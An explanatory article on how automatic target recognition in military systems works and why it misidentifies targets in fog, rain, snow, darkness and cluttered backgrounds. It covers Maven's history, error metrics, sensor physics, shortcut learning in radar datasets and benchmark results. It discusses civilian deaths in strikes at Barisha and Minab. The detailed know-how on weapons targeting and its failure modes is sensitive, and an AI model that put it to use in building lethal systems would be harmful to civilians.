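# How machine perception in weapons misidentifies targets in bad weather and among look-alike objects

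## How does a machine decide that an object is a target?

Automatic target recognition is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to target categories. The data come from cameras, infrared sensors and radar on drones, aircraft, satellites, ships and missiles. The output is a list of objects, each with a position and a name such as "truck" or "missile launcher". Armed forces want this software mainly because they collect far more imagery than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

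The software compares patterns of numbers with patterns from its training. People attach the military meaning, and no step in the process resembles a soldier's or lawyer's judgement about what one may attack.

### From a truck on a road to a box on a screen

When a drone flies over a pickup truck on a dirt road, its camera turns the incoming light into a grid of pixels, each a few numbers for brightness and colour. If each pixel covers a ten-centimetre square of ground, a truck five metres long and two metres wide fills about 50 by 20 pixels, or 1,000 of the roughly two million in a high-definition frame. The software can use only those pixels and the ones around them to decide what the object is.

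The frame then goes to a detector, a model that locates and classifies objects in an image. Most current detectors are neural networks. Engineers train them on images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled its class, adjusting the network until its boxes and classes match the human ones. On a new frame, the network produces many candidate boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for every class on its list. Several boxes usually land on the same object, and a clean-up step keeps the best one. For the truck, the scores might be 0.81 for "truck", 0.12 for "armoured vehicle" and less for everything else. The highest score is the confidence score. A model that gives a score of 0.81 is not necessarily right 81 times in 100. Engineers use the term calibration for how closely confidence scores match actual accuracy.

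Some systems divide this work between several models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace the classical division to a 1993 proposal for radar images by Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. A fast pre-screening stage discards background that plainly holds no target and passes on the regions that might. A discrimination stage examines those regions more closely and discards false alarms from natural clutter. A classifier then assigns each remaining region to one of a list of classes. Older papers often use "detection" for the pre-screening alone and newer ones for the first two stages together, so detection rates from different decades may not measure the same thing.

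In the last step, the system only compares the object's score with a threshold that someone has set, and reports the object if the score is higher. A truck that scores between 0.5 and 0.9 produces an alert if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. The US military's Maven Smart System shows the alert as a yellow box on the user's screen, and according to CSIS, human analysts remain responsible for checking the label.

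The numbers in the grid represent different things depending on the sensor. A visible-light camera records the light that objects reflect. A thermal infrared camera records the heat radiation that objects give off, so it also works in the dark. Synthetic-aperture radar sends out radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes it gathers along a flight path. It works by day or night and through cloud, but its images look much less like photographs than those from the other two sensors. Zhou and colleagues point to the radar image's grainy noise, its geometric distortions and the complicated way metal surfaces scatter microwaves, and they warn that ordinary computer vision methods do not always work on such images without adaptation.

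### A vehicle, a truck, an enemy

Detection means finding that something is on the road. Recognition means determining its type, such as a pickup truck. Identification means determining whether it belongs to the enemy, and a picture of the truck often contains no evidence either way, because farmers and militias drive the same models.

Identifying an object's type more precisely only partly helps to decide whether it is a target. Zhou and colleagues give telling a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330 as an example of what a radar classifier may have to do. A classifier that did this perfectly still would not show who was flying the aircraft or why. Under Article 52 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by its nature, which a camera can record, but a pickup truck qualifies,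 if at all, by its use. To establish that use, an observer generally needs to have watched the truck for some time or to have information from another source.

A 2019 strike in Syria shows the difference. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha, and most surveillance was aimed at the compound. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, describes how a computer-vision model detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor later told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. On this account, the software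 correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection gave no information about who was inside.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a report of a target where there is none. A false negative is a real target that the system does not report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 40 are missile launchers:

| | System reports a launcher | System reports no launcher |
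|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 36 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) |
| Some other vehicle | 24 (false positives) | 936 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of reports that are right, here 36 out of 60, or 60%. Recall is the share of real targets that the system reports, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. A brochure could also give the system's accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, which is 97.2%. That figure is correct but nearly useless, because a system that never reported anything would reach 96%.

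Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the objects a system examines. If the same system examines 10,000 vehicles that include the same 40 launchers, it still finds 36. But it wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless vehicles before (24 of 960), and at that rate it now wrongly flags 249 of 9,960. Precision drops from 60% to about 13%, even though the model is the same. This is one reason to be careful with test results from image collections in which half the pictures show a tank.

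Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better model, a better sensor or a second source of information.

The table does not separate misnamed objects from missed ones, a distinction that matters for this subject. If the system labels a tractor as a launcher, the tractor counts as a false positive. If it labels a launcher as a lorry, the launcher counts as a false negative, but so does a launcher under a camouflage net that the system never drew a box around. A recall figure therefore includes both kinds of error.

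### Three uses of the same software

The effect of a wrong label depends on how much the decision to attack relies on it. In a decision-support system, software proposes or ranks targets and people decide whether to attack. Someone could catch a wrong label before then, but might also miss it.

In other weapons, a person identifies the target and the software only guides the weapon to it. An operator marks a truck in the drone's video, and the software stores its appearance, searches for the best match in each new frame and steers towards it, even if jamming has cut the radio link. The software's typical error is to switch to another object, for instance when the truck passes behind trees and a similar one comes out. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons calls such weapons semi-autonomous.

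An autonomous weapon, by one of several definitions, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. The label and the threshold together determine what it attacks, and no one sees the yellow box before the weapon strikes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed definition as a gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that more than a decade of talks at the United Nations has not produced a consensus definition either.

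In practice, decision-support software can come close to autonomy. Rozouvan's *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System. It reports that parts of Palantir's software can run automatically except for one human step, in which a person approves a target before the system connects sensor to weapon. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that envisages AI starting actions while people monitor. At present, a person starts them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

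### What Maven is

The name Maven refers to two things that news reports often confuse. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that produces recognition models, among other things. The Maven Smart System is the platform that shows users those models' detections alongside much other information.

In a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, Kraus recounts how the project began. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, wanted software to go through drone video. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 for a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, and the demonstration helped win formal approval in April 2017. By the end of that year, Maven's models were running in Somalia, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them. The operators later got some use out of the software, although more than half of its detections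 were still wrong. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

Google, an early partner, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, which makes software for combining data, became the main industrial partner, and its prototype display grew into the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting, and the project began training models on satellite photographs as well as drone video. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to pass "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, as many as 267 in a day.

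Image recognition is now only one input among many. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, which CSIS cites. On one screen, a user can select a detected object, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. The system now also includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that they can search thousands of detections for patterns over time. If a detection were mislabeled, the error would carry over into those patterns.

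Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. The Pentagon decided in March 2026 to make it a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes officials who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. They also credit the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war against Iran. That total doesn't measure image recognition, because it includes targets such as factories, which can be found without a detector. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of 1,450 industrial targets among those struck.

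### What counts as misidentification

Misidentification means giving an object or person the wrong class or identity. Suppose a strike destroys a pickup truck carrying olives. If the software or an analyst had labelled the truck a rocket launcher, that was misidentification. Other kinds of error could have led to the same result. Analysts may have correctly recognised a launcher two streets away, but someone mistyped a digit of its position. A launcher may have stood at the truck's location a year earlier, and nobody had updated the file. Or the weapon may have had the right coordinates for the right object, but jamming of its satellite navigation carried it off course.

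These failures look the same from the ground. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a perfect recognition model would have changed the outcome. It would not have helped with the mistyped digit or the jammed weapon. It might have helped with the outdated file, but only if someone had run it on a recent image before the strike.

This matters most in the case of the missile strike of 28 February 2026 on a primary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base. Klare reports a preliminary US assessment that intelligence maps did not show it had long since become a school, which would make this an error of records. Klare calls the role of AI unclear. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Bloomberg reported in September that outdated imagery, flawed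 intelligence and overreliance on AI had all played a part. These explanations can all be true, because an outdated record can put a building on a list and a person or a model can then misidentify the building as military even when examining a current image.

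## Why do weather and light change what a recognition system sees?

A detector relies on differences in pixel values, such as those between a dark bonnet and pale gravel or along the straight edge of a cargo bed. Weather and light change those differences before any software runs. Part of the resulting loss in performance is physical, because no model can recover light that never reached the sensor. The rest arises in the model, which may fail on an image that a person can still read.

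### Fog

Fog droplets scatter away part of the light that comes from a truck, and they also scatter daylight from elsewhere into the lens. Meteorologists call this second contribution airlight. The standard model, which Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, use for daytime fog, mist and haze, adds the two together for each pixel:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

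I is the brightness the camera records, and J is the brightness the same point would have in clear air. A is the brightness of the airlight at a great distance, roughly that of the foggy horizon. The transmission t, from 0 to 1, is the share of the truck's light that gets through. It depends on the distance d between camera and truck and on the scattering coefficient β, which is larger in denser fog.

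Weather stations report visibility rather than β. In 1924 the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder assumed that an observer can just make out a black object against the horizon when 2% of its contrast remains. Setting t to 0.02 at the visibility distance V gives β = −ln(0.02)/V, or about 3.912/V.

Suppose the truck is 500 metres away. At a visibility of 10 kilometres, βd is 0.196 and t is 0.82. At 1 kilometre, the visibility below which fog officially begins, βd is 1.96 and t is 0.14. The truck and the road beside it are at nearly the same distance, so the fog adds almost the same airlight to both, and the difference between them shrinks by the factor t. About 82% of the contrast survives in the first case and about 14% in the second. With invented brightness values on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and airlight of 200, the pixels change as follows:

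| Visibility | Truck | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| 10 km | 77 | 159 | 82 |
| 1 km | 179 | 193 | 14 |

Software can stretch the 14 levels back to 100, but this also magnifies the image's random noise sevenfold. Contrast falls quickly with distance. When visibility is 1 kilometre, a truck that far away keeps only 2% of its contrast.

These percentages are estimates. The World Meteorological Organization's guide chapter *Measurement of Visibility* uses a 5% threshold instead of 2%, which makes β about 3/V and changes the two results to 86% and 22%. Lee and Shang (2016) argue in *Visibility* that Koschmieder's model works only where people can see ordinary objects tens of kilometres away. Real fog is also patchy, but the simplest version of the formula assumes uniform density.

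Researchers use the formula to add fog to clear images. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) applies ten levels of fog to each image to test drone detection. The simulated fog can only be as accurate as the distances used to calculate it. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) approximates distance by height in the picture, which makes the roof of a nearby lorry foggier than its wheels even though both are about the same distance from the camera.

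### Rain, snow, darkness and glare

The fog formula does not work for rain and snow, because raindrops and snowflakes vary too much from place to place and moment to moment. A large raindrop falls at about nine metres a second, so it travels nine centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, and the camera records a streak. Streaks break up the truck's outline and, unlike fog, add new edges to the image. A drop on the lens distorts the same patch of every frame until it runs off.

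Snow that settles on a vehicle hides the edges between bonnet, windscreen and cargo bed. Snow on the ground changes the background, so a dark truck stands out more than it would on mud, while a white one nearly disappears. A model trained only on images of trucks on brown ground may still mislabel the dark truck, despite the higher contrast.

In darkness, the main difficulty is noise. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore N/√N, or √N. With 10,000 photons, the ratio is 100. With one-hundredth of the light, the pixel collects 100 photons and the ratio falls to 10.

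Suppose the truck reflects 10% less light than the road. By day, that difference is 1,000 photons against noise of about 100, so the edge is clear. At night, it is 10 photons against noise of about 10, which is too little to tell truck from road using a single pixel. This calculation applies when photon noise dominates. In very dim light, the roughly fixed noise from the camera's electronics also matters, and the ratio of difference to noise falls even faster as the light fades.

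A longer exposure lets a camera collect more light, but it blurs a truck driving at ten metres a second. In a tenth of a second the truck moves one metre, or ten pixels if each pixel covers ten centimetres. Turning up the amplification brightens both the truck and the noise. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the noise but also removes the fine detail that separates one vehicle type from another.

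Too much light saturates a camera's pixels. Once a pixel reaches its maximum value, it records any brighter light as the same number, so software may be unable to recover any trace of a truck in the glare of a low sun.

A shadow distorts the truck's apparent shape, though the truck stays visible. With the sun 60 degrees above the horizon, a truck two metres high casts a shadow just over a metre long. At 10 degrees, the shadow is about 11 metres long, more than twice the length of the truck, and makes up most of the dark shape in a drone's image. A passing cloud can remove the shadow within seconds.

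### Heat and radar echoes

A thermal camera works at night, but it needs a difference in apparent temperature between an object and its background. Apparent temperature is the temperature inferred from the radiation reaching the camera, and it depends on the object's surface as well as its actual temperature. Bare polished metal emits little heat radiation and reflects the cold sky, so it can look colder than painted metal at the same temperature.

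Thin sheet metal heats and cools faster than soil, so a parked truck is often warmer than the ground in the afternoon and colder late at night. In between, the two reach the same apparent temperature and the truck fades into the background. Engineers call this thermal crossover. It typically happens twice a day, some time after sunrise and again around sunset. Cloud, rain and wind can keep the contrast weak for much longer by holding everything close to air temperature. A running engine still shows up, but perhaps only as a warm patch without an outline, which a system can detect but not identify.

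Imaging radar avoids most of these problems. Its wavelength is commonly a few centimetres, far larger than a fog droplet, so fog and cloud barely affect it. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, includes artificial fog for cameras and laser scanners. According to its documentation, adding fog to radar data would simulate a failure that fog doesn't cause in real radar. Heavy rain can still weaken radar echoes, especially at shorter wavelengths.

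Weather also changes radar images by wetting the ground. *Detecting the Presence of Vehicles and Equipment in SAR Imagery* (2020) explains that a pixel's brightness depends on the electrical scattering properties of the patch it covers. Vehicles usually stand out because sharp-edged objects return strong echoes, but water makes the surrounding soil and plants more reflective. Radar engineers call echoes from the surroundings clutter and measure how much a vehicle stands out by the signal-to-clutter ratio. In decibels, this is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the vehicle's mean brightness to the clutter's. If a truck is four times as bright as a dry field, the signal-to-clutter ratio is about 12 decibels. If rain then doubles the field's brightness, it drops to about 6.

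Standing water appears dark on radar because its smooth surface reflects the pulse away. The radar shadow behind a truck is also dark, so its edge disappears against the water. Dry snow lets most of the pulse through to the ground, but wet snow absorbs much of it and can hide the surface that the radar recorded on an earlier flight. These changes can also produce shapes on radar that resemble targets, which the section on look-alikes covers.

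### Why a model fails where a person does not

An analyst would probably still recognise the truck with 14% of its contrast, since fog leaves the outline in place, but a neural network may not. The network's first layers compute differences between neighbouring pixels, and later layers respond to combinations of those differences. If the truck and the road always differed by about 100 levels in its training images, nothing in the training determined what the network should do when they differ by only 14.

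Many systems rescale each image's brightness before analysing it, which helps when the whole scene is dim. It helps less with fog, because distant objects lose more contrast than near ones. When visibility is 1 kilometre, a truck 100 metres away keeps 68% of its contrast and one 500 metres away keeps 14%, so no single correction suits both. People have seen many other things in fog and can apply that experience to a vehicle they have only seen in sunshine. Networks first trained on large, varied image collections gain some of the same advantage.

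Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a central difficulty of military recognition, where unfamiliar terrain, weather and vehicles occur together. The study has co-authors from the US Army Research Laboratory.

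An ordinary test can miss the effect of weather entirely. If engineers randomly split one collection of clear images into a training set and a test set, both sets contain the same weather. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that real weather conditions last for minutes or longer, rather than varying at random from image to image, and may be rare in the data engineers used to set the detection threshold. In their tests on driving images, a threshold set on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28 to 36% at night. Looking again is also a weaker safeguard in bad weather that lasts, because the next frame contains the same fog.

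Shift can also come from the viewing angle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained radar classifiers on 40 types of civilian vehicle and varied the radar's downward angle. The classifiers were right 71 to 89% of the time at angles included in their training. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

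### Learning the field instead of the vehicle

A model can learn the wrong thing during training and still pass its tests. Training favours any pattern that separates the classes, whether or not it belongs to the object. Willison (2020), in *When data is messy*, relays an example in which the pixels a network relied on most to recognise tench, a kind of fish, showed human fingers, because most of its tench photographs were of anglers holding their catch. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Shortcut learning makes distribution shift worse, since a change of background can remove the pattern that the model relies on.

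The best-known example of weather misleading a recognition system may never have happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network correctly classifies every photograph held back for testing, then fails on new ones. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and those of empty woods on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to the early 1990s and found no primary source. The versions differ on the decade, the army, the kind of photograph and the weather. In a 1992 version by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, critics of AI, the tanks were photographed on sunny days.

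A possible origin of the tank story appears in an email from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, which the forum post *machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces. Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. Afterwards, he suggested that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern found no sign that anyone ever confirmed this. He suggests the talk may have described a project at the company Philco-Ford, which processed its aerial photographs in a way that removed absolute brightness. If so, Fredkin's objection may not have applied.

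Gwern also corrects a popular related story about a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. Researchers had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice. Gwern concludes that biased training data is a real problem but less common than such stories make it seem, partly because modern networks are trained on huge collections of images from many photographers. That argument is weaker for military radar, where labelled images are scarce and often come from a few measurement campaigns.

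The evidence from radar is much better than the evidence for the tank story. MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images showing ten types of military vehicle, has been the main benchmark for radar recognition for more than 25 years. In the standard test, networks train on images taken from one downward angle and are tested on images taken from an angle two degrees different. They now score about 99%. As early as 2004 and 2005, researchers showed that several recognition methods owed part of their high scores to background clutter that the training and test images shared.

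Shaya repeated the check with a modern network. He blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 98.5% when he kept only the central 64 by 64 pixels, which contained the vehicle.

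In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much networks rely on the ground when the vehicle is also in the image. They divided each MSTAR image into vehicle, radar shadow and surrounding ground, then calculated how much each region raised the score for the correct class, averaging over the possible combinations with the other regions. Across eight networks, the ground accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total contribution. The network with the largest share from the ground also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%.

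A radar recognition system can identify a tank partly from the grass around it. The vehicles in the training and test images stood on flat grassland at different locations, and *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) notes that the height, density and water content of grass all affect its radar echo. Li and colleagues found that the signal-to-clutter ratio differed between vehicle types in much the same way in both sets of images. When they evened out this ratio, the networks relied less on the ground, but the largest networks still used its texture. The full explanation remains uncertain because details of how the images were collected are not public. If the grass's water content is part of the cue, rain could remove that cue without changing the vehicle.

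The shortcut still works on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes, although that variety should make it less useful. With the vehicle removed, Shaya got 63.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 2.5%. When he then trained a network on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones, accuracy fell from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. Blacking out everything beyond a square around the vehicle raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar background had been misleading the network.

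That gain of eight points is small next to the drop of 74, so background outside the square explains only part of the failure. The square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle filled a box of about 45 by 45, which left plenty of unfamiliar ground inside the square. Pre-training on radar images instead of ordinary photographs did not fix the problem either. SARATR-X, which was pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, did four to six points better than the ordinary network at naming vehicles that were not in the picture.

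A recognition system can learn to associate viewing conditions with particular objects. In another experiment, Shaya trained a network on radar images of 30 vehicle types from two angles 45 degrees apart, and of ten other types from only one of those angles. When shown the ten types from the angle they lacked, the network recognised them only 9% of the time and labelled almost 90% of the images as one of the 30 other types. When no type had training images from that angle, it recognised the ten types 22.4% of the time. Shaya attributes the drop to the network treating the look of that angle as a sign of the 30 types it had seen from there. He did not test weather, but a training set in which only the tanks appear in snow could lead to the same mistake.

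## How much accuracy is lost in bad weather and poor visibility?

Measured losses range from almost none of a system's accuracy to almost all of it, depending on the weather, the object and the test method. Most such tests are modeled on ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They took the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and added 15 kinds of digital damage, including fog, frost and snow, at five strengths each. Other researchers have since applied the method to object detectors and collected photographs of real bad weather.

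Most detector studies report mean average precision, or mAP. For each class, the evaluator lowers the confidence threshold step by step, records the precision at each level of recall and averages the results. The mean over all classes is the mAP. In the common version, a predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and the area it shares with the human-drawn box is at least 50% of the area the two boxes cover together. An mAP of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the detector named 60% of objects correctly. A bus labelled as a truck lowers the score twice, as a missed bus and as a false truck.

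### Real fog, rain, snow and night

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 photographs of traffic on clear days. They then tested them, without further training, on about 3,100 photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. YOLO11m had the highest score in clear weather:

| Condition | mAP of YOLO11m | Loss relative to clear weather, all five detectors |
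|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 68% | – |
| Fog | 69% | 0–3% |
| Rain | 52% | 19–35% |
| Snow | 52% | 16–24% |
| Night | 32% | 50–63% |

Weather explains only part of this. The clear test images came from one dataset and the bad-weather images from another, so the streets and the mix of vehicles also changed. YOLO11m scored better on buses in fog (69%) than in clear weather (62%), but the foggy images contained only 23 buses. The night images contained only 22 trucks, and YOLO11m found five of them. Only about one in eight of its truck detections was correct, but trucks were also about 14 times rarer per image than in the clear test, which by itself lowers precision.

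The figures for cars are more reliable because they are based on thousands of examples. Snow barely reduced the five detectors' accuracy on cars, while rain reduced it by 6 to 15% and night by 22 to 34%.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, a drone detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 95.6% to 4.8% in the heaviest simulated fog. Earlier tests of the same type of detector, cited in the paper, found that simulated torrential rain only halved the score. The paper attributes the drop in fog to the loss of what little contrast a drone has against a plain sky.

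The loss of accuracy also depends on distance, because fog reduces the contrast of distant objects far more than that of near ones. A test on nearby traffic can therefore show almost no loss in fog that would hide a distant vehicle. An accuracy figure for fog is hard to interpret without the visibility and the distance to the object.

mAP also hides the choice that an operator has to make, because it averages over many thresholds and a system in use has only one. Taylor and colleagues looked at what it takes to keep misses down. They gave a detector a separate threshold for each condition, set so that it missed no more than about 20% of objects. In real fog, rain, snow and blowing sand, this produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. At night it produced between 43 and 117. Even at the lowest threshold they used, the detector never found 11 to 18% of the objects.

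Judging by these figures, lowering the threshold is a poor way to compensate for darkness, because an analyst who has to dismiss dozens of false boxes in every frame gains little from the software.

### Have large vision-language models narrowed the gap?

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, learn from far more varied pictures than ordinary detectors do. The evidence on whether this helps them cope better with bad weather is mixed so far, and much of it concerns tasks other than naming objects.

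*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 existing models on more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about real driving scenes. One group of questions was about whether a given sensor could see an object fully, partly or not at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 56% of these correctly in normal weather, 52% in rain, 50% in sleet, 55% in snow and 57% in fog. GPT-5 did better in sleet (54%) than in normal weather (40%).

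The paper describes a consistent decline in accuracy in bad weather, but these figures do not show one. Two other models have identical scores in all five conditions, which suggests an error in the table. Gemini also helped refine the answers that the researchers used to grade it, although people checked those answers afterwards.

A result from the same test that is more directly relevant to weapons is that both models were better at choosing a cautious action than at identifying the danger. Gemini chose the cautious action for a car in poor visibility 99.8% of the time, but correctly identified the dangerous object or area 68% of the time. GPT-5 scored 92% and 53%.

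Some losses are much larger. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) compared descriptions of road scenes based on camera images with descriptions based on radar, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The camera version scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, and its rate of "hallucination", or reporting objects that were not there, exceeded 90% in both conditions. The radar versions stayed above 0.44 in all weather. The foggy and lightly snowy drives were new to the models, so unfamiliar streets may account for part of the camera version's failure, although the radar versions faced the same streets.

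Weather may not be the worst problem for these models. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four model families with 49 kinds of simulated image damage. How bad an image looked to people only weakly predicted how much accuracy the models lost. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average on one set of questions. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resizing and warping the image. This matters for drone video because systems often compress and resize it before analysis.

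Large-scale pre-training also helps detectors somewhat. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects a user describes in words, reached an mAP of 34.3% on street scenes with artificial fog, without training on such scenes. The paper describes this result as strong, but its own method, which combines Grounding DINO with a detector trained for street scenes, consistently did better.

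### Three tests on military vehicles

Public tests on military vehicles are rare because labelled images are scarce. Three recent studies try to work around this with models trained on civilian pictures. Two simulate bad weather, and the third uses new recordings made partly in snow.

CLIP is a family of models trained on images from the internet and their captions. To classify a vehicle, CLIP compares the picture with short texts that name the candidates and picks the closest match. It can do this without training on labelled examples of those vehicles, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

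For *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 vehicle types, from the T-72 tank to an ordinary military truck. They covered between 0 and 100% of each image with grey, in steps of 5%. The grey formed either large shapes, such as a block sliding across the picture or a row of vertical bars, or small dots or streaks that imitated snow or rain.

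Dots and streaks reduced accuracy much more than large shapes covering the same area. One mid-sized model was right 81% of the time on clean images. When about 80% of the image was covered, it was right about 59% of the time with bars and about 21% with rain streaks. Guessing would be right 6% of the time. Bars leave some wheels or parts of a turret intact, whereas streaks break up every part of the vehicle.

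Maps of the image regions that most influenced a smaller model's answers support this. When streaks covered 20% of the image, these regions had already begun to spread from the vehicle to the background. At 70%, they were mostly in the background.

The study also shows why a high score on clean images can mislead a buyer. The researchers trained one CLIP model further on 16 photographs of each vehicle, first adjusting only the final step that chooses the class and then the whole model. The last column below, calculated from their results, is the average accuracy over all levels of simulated snow:

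| Version of the model | Clean images | Average in simulated snow |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% | 30% |
| Only the final step trained | 84.0% | 30% |
| Whole model trained | 93.3% | 42% |

The averages are low partly because they include images that are almost or entirely grey. But the second version gained 28 points on clean images and, on average, none in snow. With 30% of the image covered, it was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the model without further training. The paper's summary gives the second version's clean accuracy as 88.0%, but this discrepancy does not affect the finding. Training the whole model worked better, and larger models also lost less accuracy. In one family, the smallest model kept an average of 47% of its clean accuracy in simulated snow and the largest kept 71%.

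The second study, by Ranasinghe and colleagues, appears to show that rain has little effect on accuracy. A detector first located anything resembling a vehicle, and a vision-language model then named it. When GPT-4o could answer freely, its accuracy on 200 computer-generated desert images fell from 64.2% to 61.2% after the researchers added simulated rain. When the models had to choose from a list, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 66.3% to 60.8%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to describe the vehicle before choosing, it scored slightly higher with rain than without.

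These results deserve little weight because the differences in score vary far less from model to model than 13 separate measurements normally would. With free answers, all 13 models lost between 2.96 and 3.03 percentage points in the rain, although their scores ranged from 11% to 64%. The same models scored between 5.97 and 6.05 points higher on the desert images than on an unrelated set of real driving images.

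The study's examples are more informative than its averages. In one heavily degraded image, GPT-4o labelled a tank as a boat. Its explanation cited a curved hull and surrounding water, although the simulated terrain was desert. The study also used real photographs of military vehicles at different distances. When GPT-4o described the vehicle before choosing from a list, it scored 74% at one kilometre and 36% at three to five kilometres. A drop with distance is plausible, but the same caution applies to the exact figures.

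The third study, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), tested eight families of detectors on recordings that no public model can have trained on. It used 3,316 frames from 80 videos filmed for a European defence project. Drones filmed vehicles and people at a military site in France, and ground cameras did the same near Kongsberg in Norway. The vehicles included Soviet-designed tanks, armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled guns, as well as cars and vans. Trees or rain partly hid some of them.

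The detectors only had to classify objects as "person" or "vehicle", because civilian training data does not distinguish a tank from a howitzer. Even so, the best one reached an average precision of 29.3%. YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, scored 24.1%. Taylor and colleagues found that it scored 69.8% on everyday photographs under the same 50% overlap rule, although that test required it to distinguish 80 classes.

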